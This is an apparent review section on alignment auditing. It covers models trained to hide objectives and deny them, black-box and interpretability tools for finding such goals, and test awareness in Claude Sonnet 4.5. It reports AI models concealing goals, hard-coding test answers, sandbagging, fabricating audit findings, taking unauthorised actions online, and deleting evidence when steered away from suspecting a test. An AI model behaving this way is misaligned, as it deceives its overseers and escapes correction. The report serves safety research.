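An earlier game did use human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a motive in a chatbot that would explain many odd behaviours at once. The chatbot was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not this served the user. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training.

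Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe how the goal was planted. Training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

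According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With so few teams, this success rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

It is also doubtful how much interpretability contributed to the success. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes with this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Anthropic adds that the tools worked by helping an auditor trace strange behaviour back to that data. An auditor who has noticed the chocolate and can search the training data for an explanation may find the Oxford study itself.

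A 2025 follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues helps separate the two contributions. They replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave some of them a sparse autoencoder. Those agents could succeed only when the autoencoder's training data included the fake Oxford documents. Because of this result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a sparse autoencoder might be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and that it might miss any concept that is rare in its training data.

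Plain text search was very effective on this target. In a later test by the same team, agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents, often found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or something similar. Agents with access to data from every stage did worse. They seemed to assume the problem came from the later stages, and mostly searched there.

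The three teams' success is encouraging for developers auditing their own models, since developers can search the training data. But real training data may contain no document that explains the flaw. The teams' success is much weaker evidence that anyone could find a motive from the model's internals alone.

### Black-box tools did best in AuditBench

None of the tools in AuditBench give the agent access to the training data. Most of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue a piece of raw text. Each of these also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the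 results. Another tool supplies summaries of conversations already collected by Petri, an automated auditing program.

The table gives the share of runs, over all 56 models, in which the agent found the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
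| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion averages very different results. On document-trained models the rate was 86.6% with weak denial training and 82.6% with strong. The four groups of models are the same size, so the rate on chat-trained models must have averaged about 31%. The likely reason for the gap is that the training data for each document-trained model included 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, so when the model continues raw text it can produce more like them, in effect recovering pieces of that data. Denial training does little to stop this because it took place in chats.

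The results were similar for the model that favours researchers from Anthropic. Chat alone rarely exposed the favouritism, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the target treated people from other AI companies. With weak denial training, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained one.

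The five white-box tools included two steering vectors, one built from honest and dishonest answers and the other from the kind of prefilled text that draws out confessions. The other three were sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer to show which words are already likely at that layer. With weak denial training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on chat-trained ones. With strong denial training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on chat-trained ones.

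The activation oracle and the prefill-based steering vector were the best of the five, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder added little for any type of model, though there were individual successes. One target was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

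That target was also one of the 12 models, all with weak denial training, that the team had used to develop and tune its tools. Some of the white-box gain on document-trained models may therefore come from tuning on the same models. Tuning is less likely to explain the high rate for scaffolded text completion, because that rate held up on models with strong denial training, which the team did not use for tuning.

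Chat-trained models with strong denial training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better. Nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a future model that hides a goal of its own. A developer who tested tools only on document-trained models with weak denial training would be far too confident in the tools.

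Black-box tools do not succeed in every auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### When an agent has the evidence and misses it

A tool can make an investigator worse, even though an agent with a sparse autoencoder can still chat with the target and ignore the features. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested each tool's output separately from the agent, for example by telling a judge the true behaviour and asking whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help an agent that had to work out the behaviour for itself.

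In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words it would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to come up with many good prompts.

In other runs the tool distracted the agent from more useful work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone, although they more often recognised a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17). Steering the target towards honesty hurt the agent's performance more, because steered models often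 produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then investigated.

An agent may also fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder's output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue to anyone who knows the answer. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Judging whether a clue fits a known flaw is much easier than using the clue to identify an unknown flaw, which could be almost anything.

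Some of the poor results may reflect a weak investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and training can improve its auditing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained it on targets whose hidden behaviours came from their instructions. Simple rewards taught it bad habits: when rewarded for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them, and when rewarded for the right answer, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by making half of the training targets harmless. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. It had learned to run controlled experiments by varying scenarios instead of pressing the target to confess. The improvement carried over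 to AuditBench's models.

Auditors can also train the suspect model to be honest about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more. The original model always denied having such an objective. The fine-tuned one admitted it almost every time, despite instructions to keep it confidential, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the control cases. This worked far better than steering towards honesty did in AuditBench. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could repeat it from there. The AuditBench models have no such text in their instructions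 and were trained to deny the behaviour.

### How an autoencoder learns to describe activations

Natural language autoencoders might make it easier to get from evidence to a hypothesis, because their output is already in words. One model turns an activation h into a text z, and a second turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training has two stages.

The first stage is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to attend to to predict the next words. They paired each answer with the target's activation at the cutoff. One copy of the target learned to produce the answer from the activation, and another learned the reverse. Without this stage, the first copy writes nonsense because it has never had an activation as input.

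In the second stage there are no model answers to copy. The describing model writes texts for an activation, and each text earns the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², so a text that leads to a closer reconstruction earns more. The reconstructing model meanwhile learns to reduce the same distance. A penalty discourages the describing model from drifting too far from readable prose. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

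1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone reaches 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half the score of the finished tools.

The reward does not depend on whether the text is true. If the first model wrote "shipbuilding" whenever an activation was about cooking, and the second model learned to interpret the word that way, the reconstruction would be just as good. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, makes the same point in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and adds that the describing model can do its own reasoning, so a description may contain conclusions that the target model never reached.

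*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this worry on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For the warm start, the researchers asked Claude for descriptions that were false but related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The second stage then ran as usual. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm start, although a judge rated 99.3% of its claims about the text as untrue. Even with the normal warm start, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the second stage.

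One explanation is that the second model relies mostly on a few true details. Even when told to invent things, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about those last words still reached 0.67. The false claims may also follow a regular pattern that the second model can decode, as in the shipbuilding example.

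Larger autoencoders make true claims more often. The same researchers cite Anthropic's figures for the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6. Its claims about themes were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person or thing and 24% for claims that gave a detail. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of the small model that got nearly everything wrong. Reconstruction scores are therefore a poor guide to which autoencoder's claims are more often true.

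Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information does not depend on exact wording or order. But a code like the shipbuilding one would survive all these changes. They also found that deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

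People can check a description's claims about the text by reading the text, but they can't check its claims about a hidden motive that way, and those are the claims an auditor cares about. A game with a known answer offers a way to test them.

### Can an autoencoder expose a motive without the training data?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the Oxford study. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that contained none of the fake documents. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had not learned about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

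Anthropic reports that the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time when it had the natural language autoencoder but no training data. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

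A success rate of 12 to 15% may still be useful, because an auditor can run the agent many times. If each run has a 13% chance of success, 20 runs have about a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report. The auditor would then have to tell the correct reports from about 17 wrong ones, which is feasible if there is an independent way to check each suggestion.

The test favoured the tool in some ways. The researchers trained both autoencoders on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose, and training an autoencoder for each of many layers would take a lot of compute. The describing model also began as a copy of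 the flawed target, so it had already learned from the fake documents, even though its later training data did not include them. This advantage is legitimate, since an auditor of a real model could make the same copy, but the tool's descriptions may be based partly on what it learned from the documents and not only on the activation.

The earlier agent study's grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers also changed those rules. They calibrated the new rules against 22 reports that two of the researchers had graded by hand, and applied the rules to every run. The change did not improve the sparse autoencoder's results, and the tool did not reliably raise the success rate in any configuration. It produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

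The natural language autoencoder helped the agent see what the odd behaviours had in common, but did not significantly increase the number of them that the agent found. It helped when the agent had data from every stage, because agents then tended to search in the wrong place, but added nothing when the agent could search only the first-stage data, because that search was already enough.

### Comparing neurons before and after training

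Unlike a network's own neurons, both kinds of autoencoder need additional training, which can introduce blind spots and invented claims. Each neuron in the relevant part of a layer adds one fixed direction to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, so it works rather like a steering vector that is active only in certain contexts.

The usual objection to interpreting individual neurons is that one neuron does several unrelated jobs, though Cammarata has disputed this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", a word that does not appear in an automated description of when it fires.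 In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, used neurons to audit fine-tuned models. The researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for those behind the new behaviour. The audited models included some with backdoors, some that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The researchers report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

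This method starts from the weights, so the auditor does not have to guess which prompts will bring out the flaw. But it requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Comparing the two models also shows only what the fine-tuning changed, so it would reveal little if the original model already had the flaw.

### Why the success rates differ so much

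Success rates range from three out of four teams to less than 3% of runs, but the studies define success differently. In AuditBench, an agent wins if any of its ten guesses describes the behaviour. In the game with the Oxford study, it has to explain the behaviour, so listing ten of the target's odd habits would not be enough. This probably accounts for much of the difference between 35.5% for chat alone in AuditBench and less than 3% in the other game for agents without the natural language autoencoder or the training data.

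Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record because they can show an auditor only the features they have learned. They succeeded when their training data included the fake Oxford study and failed when it did not. In AuditBench, they could help with the regulation sceptic because AI governance is an ordinary topic, and general training data had given them features for it. Auditors would most like to find strange or new motives, but these are the least likely to have features of their own. A natural language autoencoder avoids this limit because it can combine ordinary words to describe an unfamiliar idea, but this also lets it describe things that are not there.

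Traces of the training data also explain part of the pattern. Text search found the Oxford study, and scaffolded text completion got document-trained models to produce more text like their training documents. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic by producing the kind of user who had appeared in training. These traces were hardest to recover in chat-trained models with strong denial training, where neither black-box nor white-box tools helped much. Narrow fine-tuning also tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations, so planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

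## Do the same tools explain behaviour that nobody planted?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by narrow fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on many texts about a single subject. If this makes the flaw much easier to find than a natural one, auditing games are a poor guide to real audits.

### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for traces of this training in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one, and the model it came from, on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens they computed

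δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original),

where the two h's are the models' activations at a middle layer. They then converted δ into words and also used it as a steering vector. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a cake-baking method.

An agent running on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to the two models. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

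Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict those texts slightly better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The team found few or no traces from ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A goal picked up during such varied training would probably be much harder to read.

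### One habit, many training recipes

Minder and colleagues tested a possible remedy, which was to add unrelated text to the training data. One unrelated text for every ten about the subject made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts the agent mostly failed. But some models also learned the false facts less well when unrelated text was added, so the flaw itself may have become weaker too.

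Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues separated the two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless habits in two models with about a billion parameters each: repeating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training recipes and adjusted them so that different versions of a habit appeared about equally often. With behaviour matched, adding an equal amount of unrelated text had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using an activation oracle, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four.

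Other choices mattered more. Putting examples of the habit into the model's original preference training, instead of adding them afterwards, often produced the models that were hardest to read. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns the habit by imitating another model's answers, also made models much harder to read. Activation oracles revealed the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in distilled ones. The figure was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned the habit through preference training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are harder to read because they never see the unnatural texts that researchers write to plant a habit.

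These results make it risky to judge a tool only on model organisms made with a single recipe. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, also found evidence that more realistic models are not always harder to interpret. Narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. Two of the cake models showed their habit equally often, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski's team, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore do badly because the test model is damaged.

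Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases about a patient's gender, age or race in Llama 3.1 8B. These models had almost none of the traces that Minder's team found, even when their training included no unrelated data, so narrow training does not always leave such traces. A refined version of the logit lens tended to detect more of the racial bias in models that were better at medicine, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation, though these are only correlations.

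To limit the damage, the team recommends preference training followed by averaging the new weights W₁ with the original weights W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 moved the model's abilities back towards the original model's and left the bias about as strong as before. The team advises against routinely adding chat data, which made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons.

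### When the model's own explanation is wrong

A tool can also seem more useful than it is if an investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case had ten fields, such as price or colour, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned no explanations, and some learned to cite fields the rule did not use.

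The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without extra information, and wrote down a likely rule. Another model then applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the investigated model's actual decisions.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
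| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a field changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea, so both measure a field's effect on the decision. In the logit lens's scores, which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation, and whether that field belonged to the rule accounted for only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

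Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. With the best possible use of all this information,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. A tool can therefore describe a model correctly and still be useless to an investigator, if the description adds nothing new about what the model will do.

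The logit lens may have done poorly partly because the models were damaged. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models with preference training, which restored much of their lost conversational ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

### An error caused by two names

The rules in Pando are still planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that nobody intended. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, takes prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and collects 30 answers to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt to test possible causes, collecting 30 new answers after each edit. A separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs, and a judge checks whether the experiments support the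 agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`.

randomNum(10, 2) picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma treated "max" as an upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The agent tried a series of edits.

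| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Both renamed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
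| Request to look for bugs added | 43% |

Renaming both parameters to neutral letters left 1 wrong answer in 30. Renaming either one alone removed most of the errors, so the problem comes from the pair of names, which together suggest a range. The rest of the script made little difference. The agent found this without access to Gemma's internals, but its experiments do not show how the names override the arithmetic inside the network.

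### Three tools and no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. For each edit, they wrote a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims from edits that had changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible because the agent had selected those edits as worth testing.

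A predictor model read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one tool up to five times. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. It gives the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
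|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the team studied another model, Qwen3-8B, or allowed more tool calls. They still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each one.

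The predictor did use the tools' output, and sometimes it helped. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code recovered from a compiled program as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never the surrounding code. The predictor inferred that Gemma had memorised the association, and correctly predicted that it would make the same mistake if shown the fragment alone. In another case, a user asked Gemma to look up a Twitch streamer's goals without naming a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

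The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001. The hints mostly repeated what the predictor could already read, which is the situation that the inequality from Zhong's team describes.

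The predictor also tended to treat a missing connection as evidence that no connection existed. With the natural language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

When a flaw has been planted, investigators can use an easier strategy. They can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, such as the secret word in a model trained to conceal one. In Karvonen's cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt. Finding "max" and "min" in Gemma's activations would be unsurprising and would not show that the names caused the error. This difference is probably a large part of why tools that did well in some auditing games failed here.

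### How far the null result reaches

The tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and steering the model would nearly reveal it. The rule makes sense for this test, but it excludes the best way to check whether a model uses the information a tool reads from its activations. They also did not test gradient methods, the only white-box tools that helped in Pando.

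A careful reader also had a good chance of guessing the cause from the conversation, because the researchers selected behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt could explain. Removing their quality filters did not change the result, but every claim was still about a prompt edit. The test therefore provides little evidence about motives that the conversation does not reveal.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that a tool's failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for questions that nobody can check. Such failures are a good reason to distrust a tool's account of a hidden motive until other evidence supports it. They are weaker evidence that the tool cannot detect one at all, because a hidden motive may be more like the secret word than like the names in the script.

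The activations may also lack the causal information, or the tools may fail to extract it. In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour. It became about as good at judging new claims as Claude Opus 4.8 was from the conversation alone. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, did equally well. Qwen seemed to have learned facts about its habits that any model could learn, and there was no sign that it could use information from its internals.

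Supporters of these tools often value them for suggesting explanations that people can check. Karvonen and colleagues questioned this benefit by returning to four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural language autoencoder to explain a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without giving the cause. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the tool's suggested cause at least 60% of the time.

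This shows that the explanations were not hard to think of, although the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. One case was about planning rhymes, and the models may have known of Anthropic's earlier work on that. A list of guesses also does not show which guess is right. In another case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with the answers left in the original language. Editing prompts could show when the model switches language, but a developer would still have to find the faulty data to fix the problem. A tool that points towards the data could save time even if the explanation is obvious.

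### Investigating real incidents

Investigators of a real incident can use any method, including interventions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

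Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. An agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, which led to three of the incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The incidents are harder to explain than to find, because a model that believed it was in a simulation and one that suspected otherwise but carried on could produce much the same transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It gives the same explanation for a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which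 Claude Mythos 5 was allowed to use the internet but took unauthorised actions online.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its situation drove its decisions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into these investigations, and Lindsey writes that the team shifted towards present-day safety work partly because they are needed. This shows that investigators want white-box evidence, but it does not measure uplift. A single incident has no comparison group working without the tools and no known answer to score against. Investigators can still test some explanations, for example by rerunning the task with a different description of the simulation.

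A smaller study shows how an intervention can support an explanation of unplanted behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

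Goel and colleagues call this work preliminary. They also had an advantage over someone investigating an incident, because they already knew which sentence in the prompt caused the wrong answers. The white-box work identified part of the mechanism linking that sentence to the answer, and the intervention showed that the mechanism mattered.

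## How can testers tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test?

A sentence about harmful intent changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, and signs that a conversation is a test can also change a model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its test results will be better than its behaviour in use.

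Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. It misbehaves at rate r₁ in the tests it recognises and at rate r₀ everywhere else. The measured rate is then

a r₁ + (1 − a) r₀.

If a model recognises 80% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time whenever it doesn't recognise a test, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 2%. They could discard every run in which the model's output mentions a test, but this works only if the output does so every time the model recognises one.

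### A perfect score for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran into this problem shortly before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports tests on 100 synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against itself. The earlier model Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5's output included a remark that it seemed to be in a test.

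Outside testers noticed the same behaviour. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

UK AISI found that Sonnet 4.5, when asked, could tell tests from real use about as well as earlier models could. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model had this ability early in training, and that later training made it pay more attention to whether it was being tested.

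A comparison of the internals of an early version of the model with those of the final version supports this. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's middle layer and found that, on the honeypots, the feature that had strengthened most was one for fake or suspicious content. They measured it only on the text of the scenarios, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests. Other changes suggested a real improvement. For example, a feature linked to harmful AI characters had weakened.

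### Steering the model away from suspicion

The researchers then weakened the model's representation of tests and ran the honeypots again. They made one of their steering vectors by taking the activation at the end of a sentence that described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and subtracting the activation for a matching sentence in which the assistant was just "having a conversation with a user". Three more vectors came from similar pairs, such as a fictional scenario and a real one. Another ten were sparse autoencoder features, including the one for fake or suspicious content and one for living in a simulation or dream.

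They subtracted each of these 14 vectors in turn at every token, choosing the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that did not garble the model's output.

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, and some made it misbehave. The team repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
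|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model played a company assistant that had been secretly sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete them and promised to be open about what had happened. With the testing vector subtracted, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The original refusal didn't mention a test, so discarding runs that mention one would not have excluded this run.

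The team also steered the model during longer conversations with an automated auditor. One scenario put the model in charge of a mine whose waste was poisoning the water of nearby villages. Without steering, the model called the scenario a test and refused to take part. When the team subtracted the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model kept production going and described the harm to the villagers as a manageable trade-off. In most of the failures, the model went along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario rather than pursuing a bad goal of its own.

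### Why one pair of sentences was enough

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the most effective steering vector came from a single pair of prompts and that sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. DeepMind's interpretability team had expected autoencoders to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like recognising a test.

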